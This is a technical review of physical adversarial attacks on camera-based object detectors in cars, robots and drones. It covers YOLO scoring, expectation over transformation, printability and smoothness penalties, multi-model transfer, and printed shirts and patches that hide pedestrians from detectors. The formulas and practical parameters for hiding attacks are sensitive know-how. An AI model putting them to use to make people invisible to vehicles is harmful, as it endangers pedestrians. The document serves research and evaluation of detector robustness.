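# Physical adversarial examples against vehicles and robots in crowded public spaces

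## How machines among people recognise objects, and how they can be misled

A physical adversarial example is a real object, such as a sticker, poster, printed shirt or road marking, with a pattern designed to make a neural network misread camera images that include it. The consequences are most direct for machines that move among people. Driver-assistance cars steer and brake under a human driver's supervision, while robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Delivery robots share the pavement with pedestrians, service robots work in places such as shops and airports, and drones fly over streets and public events. They all have to detect people and obstacles in time to avoid them, and most rely at least partly on cameras to do it.

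Research has concentrated on cars. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, divides the driving studies into traffic signs, traffic lights, vehicles, road lines, depth estimation and LiDAR (distance measurement by laser), and discusses robots only as a potential risk. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how a car turns sensor data into movement. Sensors capture images and distances. Software filters and synchronises these data and, where there are several sensors, may combine them. Learned models then locate, classify and track objects, and the planning and control functions use the results to set speed and steering. A robot or drone with separate perception and planning modules works in broadly the same order.

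A printed pattern enters this chain in the scene, before the first step, so the attacker needs no access to the machine's electronics. Wei and colleagues call an attack physical if it changes the object or the light that reaches the sensor, and digital if it changes pixels after the camera has recorded them.

### From image to box

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. Object detection is harder because the detector must output a box around each object in view, each with a class and a confidence score. Many attack studies use detectors from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which process the whole image in a single pass. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes one version, YOLO v2.

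The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five candidate boxes for every cell, 1,805 in all. For each candidate it outputs a position and size, a box confidence (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the likeliest class and discards the candidate if the product lies below a fixed threshold. In the original YOLO, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, wrote the score as

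Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

where IoU, intersection over union, is the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Here it compares the predicted box with the true one, so that the score reflects fit as well as class.

Several candidate boxes usually remain around the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the extras. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the procedure. The method keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, then repeats with the best box that remains. Some newer detectors skip this step. According to the table of versions in *YOLO26* (2026), YOLOv10 and YOLO26 output one box per object directly. They still score each box, so a machine that uses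 them needs a cut-off score.

The table gives an invented example of how a pattern can change the result of this calculation. A pedestrian stands in front of a robot whose detector has a threshold of 0.25, the default in YOLO v2. Three candidate boxes cover the pedestrian, and each cell gives box confidence × probability of "person".

| Candidate | Plain shirt | Printed shirt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 |
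| B | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18 |
| C | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 |

With the plain shirt, C scores below the threshold and A and B pass. Both boxes measure 40 by 120 pixels and B lies eight pixels to the right of A, so they share 3,840 pixels out of 5,760 and their IoU is 0.67. This exceeds the suppression limit of 0.5, so the detector discards B and reports A as one person with a score of 0.86. With the printed shirt, every candidate scores below 0.25 and the detector outputs nothing. The planning software then has no pedestrian to brake for unless another sensor or an earlier frame supplies one.

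Two details of the example carry over to real attacks. The threshold matters: Eykholt and colleagues set theirs at 0.1, and at that value box A would have survived the printed shirt. A low threshold makes hiding harder, at the price of more false alarms. The attacker also has to push down every candidate, because if only A had collapsed, B would have taken its place with 0.72. Eykholt and colleagues therefore had their optimisation minimise the largest score that the target class reached in any box of any cell,

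J(x, y) = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, y, f(x))

where x is the scene, y the class to be hidden and f(x) the detector's full output. Once that maximum is below the threshold, the object is gone.

### Hiding, appearing and misclassification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. An attack on a classifier can only produce a wrong label, but a detector outputs a list of labelled boxes, which can be wrong in more ways. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. A misclassification attack leaves the box in the right place but makes the class wrong, as when a detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms hiding and appearing; Eykholt and colleagues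 call these attacks disappearance and creation.

Hiding fits the definition even though nothing in the example above received a wrong label. "Person" still had a probability of 0.70 in box A with the printed shirt, but the correct output for that image is a list with one person in it, so an empty list is wrong. The attacker also uses the same method, optimising a pattern against the network's scores. For a machine among pedestrians, hiding is the error that could most obviously lead to an injury, whereas an appearing attack would more typically cause needless braking or keep a robot from moving.

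These categories overlap. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023), a paper on defending LiDAR detectors, treats a misclassification as a hiding attack combined with an appearing attack, because the true object vanishes and a false one takes its place. The paper does not count hiding attacks as properly physical, because they are untargeted and the attacker has to set out a printed object beforehand. That distinction is reasonable for comparing attacks on a chosen car, but it is less useful in a public space, where a person can wear the printed object and an attacker may not care which vehicle comes past.

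### From invisible noise to the printed patch

Research on adversarial examples began with image changes too small for people to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term for images altered just enough to change a classifier's answer, and they found such an alteration for every sample they tried. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much faster method. If a unit in the network adds up *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, then shifting every input by a tiny ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel changes by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving each pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. Kurakin, Goodfellow and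 Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed such images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. With pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 255, the classifier was right on 36.4% of the altered pictures, against 79.8% of the unaltered ones photographed the same way. The camera pointed nearly straight at the page, a restriction that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also stresses. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead optimised a conspicuous round sticker to work in any picture and at any position. When they laid it on a table beside a banana, a classifier that had reported "banana" with 97% confidence reported "toaster" with 99%.

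All of this concerned classifiers, and it was not obvious that detectors could be fooled too. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) tested printed signs in a simulated drive-by and reported that the attacks failed. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) took stop signs that had fooled a classifier and found that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised them. It attributed this to the classifier having received a neat crop of the sign, whereas a detector must find its own box around the sign, whatever the sign's size and angle. A year later, Eykholt and colleagues optimised their attack directly on a detector's scores while varying the sign's size, position and perspective. YOLO v2 missed their stop-sign poster in 72.5% of outdoor video frames and a sign with stickers in 63.5%. The 2017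 results hold for the patterns tested, but they do not show that detectors are immune in general.

### What the attacker knows, and what carries over

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the model's scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know these. They may instead send trial images to the target and observe its outputs, or optimise the pattern on a public substitute, called a surrogate model, and rely on it also working on the target. Most of the results above are white-box. An attack on a commercial vehicle would usually be black-box, because manufacturers rarely publish their models.

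Model transfer occurs when a pattern made to fool one model also fools another. In an early test, Szegedy and colleagues measured it on small networks that read handwritten digits. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% in a network with two layers of 100, while stronger random noise caused no errors. Examples made on the smaller network caused an error rate of 6.6% in the larger one.

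Physical transfer is a separate property: a pattern that works as a digital file also works after someone has printed and filmed it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, express the difference in one line,

x_adv = x + R(M(δ), c)

where δ is the digital pattern, M is its manufacture (printer, ink, paper or cloth) and R is its re-recording by a camera under conditions c. Both M and R lose detail. Kurakin and colleagues measured the loss as a "destruction rate", the share of successful digital examples that no longer fool the classifier after printing and photographing. For the crude one-step method it was 12.5% at the setting given above. For a more refined method, which had cut the classifier's accuracy on the digital files to 1%, it was 72.2%. The stronger digital attack was the weaker physical one, apparently because it depended on fine detail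 that the photographs did not preserve. The mismatch can run the other way as well. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the print experiment with patterns optimised on the network's predictions for photographed prints; in many cases these brought accuracy on photographs to zero, yet they performed poorly as digital files.

An attack on an unknown machine in the street needs both kinds of transfer at once, and the losses may compound. Eykholt and colleagues made a stop-sign poster to fool YOLO v2. In the laboratory, it fooled YOLO v2 in 85.6% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 85.9%. Outdoors, the rates fell to 72.5% for YOLO v2 and 40.2% for Faster R-CNN. Similarly, a printed sticker made by Brown and colleagues fooled a third-party phone app only when the sticker filled a large part of the picture.

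### Measures and the ladder of evidence

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials or frames in which the attack reached its goal, so its meaning depends on what the researchers counted. Kurakin and colleagues counted photographs, and Eykholt and colleagues counted video frames. The original YOLO processed 45 frames per second, so a car at 60 km/h receives 45 lists of detected objects while it covers about 17 metres. A success rate of 70% over those frames could mean that the detector missed a pedestrian for one long stretch, or that the misses were scattered, with a correct detection every few frames. Tracking software may be able to fill in scattered misses. The rate also needs to be compared with the error rate on unaltered images, which was 20% in the 2016 experiment.

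Average precision (AP) summarises, from 0 to 100%, how well a detector finds one class. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and AP averages precision over different levels of recall. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) gives the usual convention, which counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5, and a stricter one that averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Many attack papers report how far a pattern lowers AP. This measure is convenient but indirect, because AP depends on how the boxes rank against one another, while a machine keeps only the boxes that score above a fixed score threshold. A pattern that lowered all scores in proportion could leave AP unchanged and still make the machine miss people.

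The setting of a test matters at least as much as its metric. The evidence in this field forms a ladder of five rungs:

1. **Digital images.** Researchers paste the pattern into stored pictures and run a model on them. Brown and colleagues did this with 400 pictures for each size of patch. Printer, lens and motion play no part.
2. **Simulation.** A rendered world supplies changing views and sometimes a vehicle that reacts to them. Gupta and Passerone cite a camouflage pattern that misled vehicle detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. The result is only as good as the rendering of light, material and camera.
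3. **Printed test on a research model.** Someone makes the object, films it and feeds the video to a publicly available model, on a desk or on a test rig. The stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018 belong here.
4. **Test on a production machine.** Researchers show the object to a car, robot or drone as customers buy it, with its own model, tracking and other sensors, and record what the machine displays or does. Only here can an error in the network's output be compared with the behaviour of a finished product.
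5. **Event in the wild.** Somebody outside a study uses a pattern against a machine in service, and there is enough of a record to attribute the machine's error to the pattern.

A success rate measured at one stage of testing does not carry over to the next. Rates vary even among physical tests. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues tested worked in 85% of video frames in the laboratory but 63.5% outdoors, and the researchers left open whether they would work against moving vehicles or real autonomous cars.

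## How a printed pattern survives distance, angle and light

A printed pattern's size, shape and colour in a camera image vary with distance, angle and light, so a pattern optimised for a single image will often fail in the next one. Researchers therefore optimise it over many simulated views and add terms to the optimisation objective that keep it printable and coarse enough for a camera to record.

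### One pattern for many views

A common way to write the image that reaches the detector is as a composition of patch and scene,

x_adv = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where x is the image without the patch and P is the flat digital pattern. A is a transformation that resizes, turns and shades the pattern as a camera would record it. M is a mask of the same size as the image, with 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the image consists of the transformed patch, and outside it the scene stays as it was. The attacker controls only P. That is a much tighter restriction than in the early digital attacks, which could change every pixel, including those of the sky and the road.

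Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to make one pattern work in many views. Applied to a patch, the method looks for

P* = arg max over P of E[ S(f(M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x)) ]

where E is the average over images x and transformations A, f is the detector and S measures the attacker's success. For a hiding attack, S can be the negative of the highest score that "person" reaches in any candidate box. Nobody can compute the average over all possible views, so the program draws a random batch of images and transformations and pastes the pattern into each. It then calculates how every point of the pattern should change to raise the average success, takes a small step in that direction and draws a new batch.

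Suppose that an attacker compares patterns by their average success rate across three equally likely viewing positions. A finely tuned pattern succeeds in 99% of attempts from straight ahead but in 5% from each of the other two positions, so it averages 36%. A cruder pattern that succeeds in 70% of attempts from every position has a higher average, although it is weaker from straight ahead. But a pattern with success rates of 100%, 100% and 10% also averages 70%, so a good average can hide a position from which the attack nearly always fails.

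Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier. They altered 1,000 pictures, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and the classifier output that class in 96.4% of random simulated views. For solid objects, they included the rendering of the surface in the transformation, and they 3D-printed two of the results, a turtle and a baseball. In 100 photographs of the turtle from many sides, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. It labelled the baseball "espresso", the intended class, in 59 of 100 photographs. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, which is a large part of why patches meant for the street are so conspicuous.

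### Keeping the pattern printable, smooth and inconspicuous

EOT alone may produce colours that no printer can make, or a speckle that disappears a few metres away. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore put further terms into their method, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations). It looks for the change δ to a road sign that minimises

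λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ L(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*) ]

L is the gap between the classifier's output and the class y* that the attacker wants, and T moves the change along with the sign in each photograph. The first term penalises the size of the change, with a weight λ, and the mask M confines it to chosen parts of the sign. NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work on fooling face recognition with printed glasses:

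NPS = Σ over colours p in the pattern of Π over printable colours q of |p − q|

If p equals any printable colour, one factor of the product is zero, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is large for a colour far from everything the printer can make. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method. They had noticed that printers reproduce pale, low-saturation colours more faithfully, so they capped the saturation of every point.

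Smoothness came in with the attack on detectors. When Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2 to YOLO v2 in 2018, the size penalty left the patterns pixelated, and they worked less well the further away the camera was. The researchers replaced it with total variation,

TV(P) = Σ |P(i+1, j) − P(i, j)| + |P(i, j+1) − P(i, j)|

which adds up the differences between neighbouring points. On a grid of four by four points, a black-and-white chequerboard has a total variation of 24, while a grid with a black left half and a white right half has 4. Penalising the sum pushes the optimisation towards large blotches, and the researchers found that this extended the range of the attack.

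Adding a term for resemblance to the optimization keeps the altered object close to an innocent picture but makes the attack less effective. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) made stop signs meant to be detected as a person by Faster R-CNN. They left the white lettering untouched so that people could still read the sign, and varied the weight on resemblance. The more conspicuous version succeeded in 13 of 15 photographs and the subtler one in 2. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with stickers limited to the red of the sign itself, which worked in only about 30% of outdoor frames.

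For a printed shirt, the transformations must also include the stretching and creasing of cloth, or the pattern will be optimised only for a flat surface.

### From the printer to the detector's input

Printers have a limited range of colours and reproduce even those with some error. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy differed from one 3D print to the next, so a fixed correction would not have removed the error. Instead, they added random colour shifts to the transformations.

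Viewing angle distorts the print. A flat sign turned by an angle θ keeps its height, but its apparent width shrinks by a factor of cos θ, so at 60° it looks half as wide. At 60° and a distance of five feet, Faster R-CNN recognised all three of Chen and colleagues' conspicuous stop signs, which they attributed to not having simulated this distortion in their optimisation. Zhao and colleagues did simulate changes of perspective, and their hiding stickers worked better at 60° (83% of frames on average) than from straight ahead (60%). YOLO v3 recognised the unaltered sign about as well from the side as from straight ahead, so a weaker detector does not explain the difference. It seems that an attacker can largely prepare for the effect of viewing angle, at least up to 60°.

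Light changes the brightness and contrast of the print. Zhao and colleagues filmed under sun and under cloud at the same time of day. In sunshine, their posters for an appearing attack worked well between 5 and 15 m, where the camera recorded them more clearly, but then failed rapidly with distance, which they attributed to reflections. The attack worked best in bright light that did not fall directly on the print. Eykholt and colleagues found that in poor light the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and the attack failed.

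Motion blur smears the image while the shutter is open. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing its effect when they filmed from a car at 6 and 30 km/h. On a straight road, the hiding attack succeeded in 75% of frames at the lower speed and 72% at the higher one. At a crossroads, it succeeded in 64% and 60%. The higher speed evidently weakened the attack only slightly, but the day was sunny, when exposures are short, so the result may not hold at dusk.

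Most colour cameras record one of three colours at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels. Software then reduces noise, adjusts contrast and often compresses the picture. All of this can alter fine colour detail. The printed-sign studies used phones, a webcam and a single-lens reflex camera, so their results include the effects of this processing, but the studies did not measure those effects separately. The cameras in vehicles and robots may process images differently.

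Finally, the software usually resizes the picture to fit the detector's input. How much this removes depends on how large the object was to begin with, and a simple camera model gives the size. In a pinhole camera, an object of width W at distance Z covers

w = F × W / Z

pixels, where F is the focal length expressed in pixels. The table uses F = 1,000. Its last column assumes that the camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and that the software shrinks it to 416, an input width common in patch studies.

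| Distance | 0.75 m sign | 0.3 m shirt print | Surface covered by one pixel | Sign after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 15 pixels | 6 pixels | 5 cm | 3 pixels |
| 25 m | 30 pixels | 12 pixels | 2.5 cm | 6–7 pixels |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 30 pixels | 1 cm | 16 pixels |

A camera can show a light stripe beside a dark one only if each fills at least a pixel. At 25 m, where a pixel covers 2.5 cm, narrower stripes merge into their average colour. If a shirt print 30 cm wide consists of 300 by 300 coloured points, each point is a millimetre wide and a single pixel averages 625 of them. Once the image is shrunk for the detector, the whole print is less than three pixels wide and hardly any pattern remains. Shrinking also leaves the detector with less detail of the person, since someone 1.7 m tall is 68 pixels high in the original image and 15 in the reduced one. Keeping the full resolution,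 or enlarging the part of the picture that shows the road ahead, helps the detector but also preserves the attacker's pattern.

With the same geometry, a camera turning at 30° per second with an exposure of a hundredth of a second blurs the image by about five pixels, which is a third of the sign's width at 50 m.

For driving, the far end of the range matters most. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h on a dry road. A hiding attack that worked only beyond 10 m could still delay braking, but one that worked only within 10 m would start too late to keep the car from recognising the sign. At 20 m, the sign in the table is about 38 pixels wide, so the pattern has to rely on blotches several centimetres across. For appearing attacks, Zhao and colleagues nested two patterns in one poster, using the centre for short distances and the whole surface for long ones.

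### The dispute of 2017 and the printed signs

In mid-2017 it was still unclear whether printed patterns could fool a moving camera. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, by Jiajun Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois, cast doubt on this in July. The group photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures with three standard methods to fool the YOLO detector. They then printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 m, equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away. An iterative method hid the sign in every digital crop, but 32% of its prints failed to fool the detector at 0.5 m and 86% failed at 1.5 m. When the group drove towards posters mounted on a real stop sign, the detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames but otherwise treated altered and unaltered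 prints alike. The group expected that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would reach the right decision.

These experiments fairly tested the attacks of the day, but those attacks were poorly suited to the task. The group optimised each pattern for one picture, without varying its size or angle. Their objective also pushed down the detector's entire output, including the box coordinates, which the paper acknowledges was wasted effort. At 1.5 m, YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of those altered by the iterative method, which left little room for an attack to show an effect.

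In the same table, however, patterns made with the one-step method against a traffic-sign classifier became more effective with distance. YOLO detected them 70% as often as unaltered prints at 0.5 m, but only 23% as often at 1.5 m. The paper attributed this to the patterns being coarser, a property that later attacks enforced with total variation.

In the same month, Eykholt and colleagues introduced RP2, which they optimised over photographs of real signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels because they thought that synthetic transformations alone would miss physical effects. In their laboratory test, with black and white stickers on a real stop sign, one classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, and a second classified it as "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of 15. They counted a success only where the classifier recognised the unaltered sign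 from the same position, a control that later studies often lack. They had cropped every picture to the sign by hand, and when they cropped semi-randomly instead, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%.

The Illinois group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which reported that detectors still recognised the RP2 signs. The paper argued that cropping closely around a sign and resizing the image to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a pattern aimed at a detector must also work when it is shifted within the box. It left open whether such patterns could exist. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by members of the same group, reported physical objects that fooled both detectors, although the changes had to be large.

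In 2018 three teams printed signs that they had optimised against detectors from the start. Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, which proposes many regions of the picture and then classifies each, so they optimised against all the proposed regions together. They drove towards an altered stop sign with a real one beside it as a control. The detector recognised the real sign in every frame. In the 405 frames with the sign designed to be detected as a person, it labelled that sign a person in 190, failed to detect it in 214 and labelled it a stop sign in one.

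Eykholt and colleagues varied the sign's position during optimisation because their first patterns against YOLO had failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture. Zhao and colleagues achieved the longest range. They disturbed the detector's internal layers as well as its output, and pasted the sign into plausible street scenes found with a search engine instead of random backgrounds. Against YOLO v3, the street scenes raised average success from 31% to 53% of frames, and disturbing the internal layers added another seven percentage points.

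The table compares how far the tests went and what happened outdoors or from a moving vehicle.

| Study | Target | Distances and angles | Outdoor or moving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, 2017 | YOLO | Prints at 0.5 and 1.5 m | One altered sign misread, in two frames |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Classifiers on cropped signs | 1.5–12 m, 0–60° | Stickers: 84.8% and 87.5% of sampled frames, up to 32 km/h |
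| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | Faster R-CNN | 1.5–12 m, 0–60° | Sign recognised in at most one frame per drive, 8–24 km/h |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | YOLO v2 | From 9 m | Poster: 72.5% of frames; stickers: 63.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2018 | YOLO v3 | Up to 25 m, 0–60° | Hiding: 60–75% of frames, up to 30 km/h |

Later attacks superseded the sceptics' results, but the sceptics' suggestion of a majority vote over frames is harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues measured success over runs of 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 seconds of video. Most of their sticker designs fooled YOLO v3 in somewhat more than half of all outdoor frames, but in more than 93% of frames in the best run beyond 10 m. A majority vote over that run would have failed. These experiments did not connect the detector to a car's controls, so they show only an effect on the model.

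Another objection is that the numbers, even if accurate, may not matter much. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign, or knocking it down, takes far less expertise than RP2, and that a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. This is persuasive for signs, because a map can store their positions, but less so for pedestrians, whose positions no map records. A printed shirt also draws less attention than a bag over a sign.

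### Which conditions matter most

Of the conditions Zhao and colleagues varied, surroundings made the largest difference. Their hiding attack on YOLO v3 worked in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. When they repeated the comparison digitally, changing only the background, the rates were 89% and 73%. Background alone may therefore explain 16 of the 39 percentage points, and the rest presumably comes from light, reflections and other physical differences. The outdoor rate rose from 53% to 76.6% when the stop sign had no pole, apparently because the detector had learned to associate stop signs with poles.

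Studies differ on whether distance weakens an attack. Zhao and colleagues hid the sign in 89% of frames at 20–25 m and in 70% at 10–15 m. Their appearing attack worked better at close range, with over 98% success at 5–10 m on a cloudy day. By contrast, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a hiding patch weakened with distance over a much shorter range. In 540 phone pictures of a printed patch, the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m.

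With distance, the camera records less of the pattern, which weakens every patch, but it also records less of the real object, which helps a hiding attack but not an appearing one. A study therefore needs to measure the detection rate without a patch at each distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) does this with cut-out figures of people. Detection weakened with distance even without a patch or with a random one, and the additional effect of the optimised patches also tended to shrink. The results were erratic, possibly because of losses in the camera and ambient light, according to the paper. Its own patches, made of clusters of similar colour instead of independently chosen points, had a stronger effect than a conventional patch at most viewing angles. This is consistent with clusters surviving pixel averaging better than single points.

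Many recent tests of printed patterns place them close to the camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and its patches were strongest at 1 to 1.5 m. The paper calls these distances moderate, which may be true for an indoor robot, but a car has to detect a pedestrian many times further away.

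*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a test on four photographs of bottles, taken from 40 to 54 cm away. With the printed patch, YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair in one picture and a television in another. It labelled two new bottles correctly, one with 81% confidence, but put the box in the wrong place. Four pictures are too few to tell whether the new objects or the slightly greater distance weakened the attack.

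### Carrying a print over to an unknown model

A printed pattern that depends on the peculiarities of one network may have no effect on another. Chen and colleagues tested the 15 laboratory photographs of their "person" sign on other public detectors. One variant of Faster R-CNN missed the stop sign in 14 of them and another recognised it in all 15, so a similar design did not guarantee transfer. Eykholt and colleagues made stickers for YOLO v2 that hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in only 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. Their poster, which covered the whole sign, transferred better.

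How well a pattern works on other detectors also depends on the surrogate model used to make it. Zhao and colleagues ran videos of their printed signs through several detectors they had not used in the optimisation. Outdoors, hiding patterns made on Faster R-CNN worked in 58% to 78% of frames, depending on the detector, while those made on YOLO v3 mostly worked in fewer than 20%. On Mask R-CNN, which is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN, the appearing attack made on YOLO v3 worked in 56.2% of outdoor frames, compared with 9% for the hiding attack. The researchers suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real one hard to hide and a false one easy to create.

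An attacker who does not know the target can optimise one pattern on several surrogates together. The objective becomes a weighted sum,

P* = arg min over P of Σ α_m L_m(P)

where L_m is the attack's remaining error on surrogate m and α_m is its weight. This extends the idea behind EOT from views to models. With a single surrogate, the optimisation is free to use any quirk of that network. With two, a quirk of one network lowers only one part of the sum, while a change that disturbs features used by both lowers the whole. The result is more likely to affect a third network that has learned similar features, although nothing guarantees that it has.

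*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this to YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and kept a third detector, SSD, for testing. It measured mean average precision (AP averaged over all object classes), which is lower when the attack is stronger, on a standard set of photographs with digitally inserted patches.

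| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Earlier patch made on YOLOv5 alone | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| Patch made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

On SSD, which was not a surrogate for either patch, the patch made with two surrogates produced a drop about five percentage points larger than the older, single-surrogate patch did. The patches also differ in other ways, so the second surrogate may not explain the whole difference. On a second collection of photographs, the older patch was slightly stronger against YOLOv5, its own surrogate, and weaker against the other two detectors, as expected if it had specialised. Adding SSD as a third surrogate lowered the average over the three detectors only from 28.3% to 27.7% and required much more computation.

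Zhu and colleagues also adjusted the weights during optimisation so that no single surrogate dominated, but removing this feature changed the results by less than half a percentage point. Removing the total variation term, which keeps the pattern smooth, weakened the attack more: precision on Faster R-CNN rose from 29.3% to 37.8%. The test was digital, so printing and distance do not explain the benefit of smoothness. Smooth patterns may rely less on details that only one network responds to.

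There is less evidence for printed patterns. Zhu and colleagues tested their patches indoors and on vehicles outdoors and describe the success rates as consistently high, but they give only example pictures and no rate. Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 58% to 78% on filmed stop signs, which is better evidence of how well printed patterns transfer, even though the detectors they tested date from before 2019.

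## Clothing and patches that hide people from detectors

The most dangerous error a detector can make about a person is to miss them. A pedestrian labelled as a bicycle still registers as an obstacle, but if a pedestrian has no detection box, nothing prompts the machine to slow down for them, even if it detects everyone else on the crossing. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that regulators take a similar view, since the US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires a 100% pass rate in its prescribed test.

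As with stop signs, the attacker has to push down the highest score that any box on the person reaches. The basic objective is to minimise

L(P) = E[ max over boxes j on the person of p_j ] + λ TV(P)

where p_j is the score that box j gives to "person", E is again the average over images and transformations, and λ sets the weight of the total variation.

### From a board to a T-shirt

People vary in build, clothing and pose, with no fixed spot on the body for a pattern, whereas stop signs all have the same shape and nearly the same red. To handle this variation, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a single pattern over many people. They ran YOLO v2 on photographs of pedestrians from the Inria dataset and pasted the pattern onto the middle of every person it detected, randomly changing the pattern's size, rotation and brightness. This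 produced a square about 40 cm wide for a person to hold in front of the body.

They compared three scores that the pattern could lower. The percentages are the share of people YOLO v2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4. The value without a patch is 100% by definition, because they used the detector's output on the unaltered photographs as the ground truth.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
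| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the probability of "person" | 77.6% |
| Lowers box confidence × probability of "person" | 39.3% |
| Lowers box confidence | 26.5% |

When the objective included the class, the optimisation tended to produce patches that made the detector label the person as something else, and one patch came to resemble a teddy bear. This would be enough to fool a surveillance camera that counts people. A vehicle might still brake for a teddy bear, so the last row is more worrying.

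These figures all come from digital images. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding the patch printed on a board and reported that it worked well when held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

A shirt is easier to carry through a street than a board, but it creases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured how. They filmed people walking in a shirt with a printed chequerboard, located its corners in each frame and matched them between frames. A thin-plate spline, a formula for smoothly bending a flat sheet, then gave the movement of all the points in between:

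Δ(q) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ c_i U(‖q_i − q‖), with U(r) = r² log r

Here Δ is the displacement of a point q = (u, v) in one direction, and the q_i are the chequerboard corners. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole print, and the sum adds local bending around each corner. The program solves for the coefficients a and c that best reproduce the measured movement of the corners, once for horizontal and once for vertical displacement. It then applies these deformations to the adversarial pattern during optimisation, so that EOT covers the creases of real cloth as well as changes of size and light.

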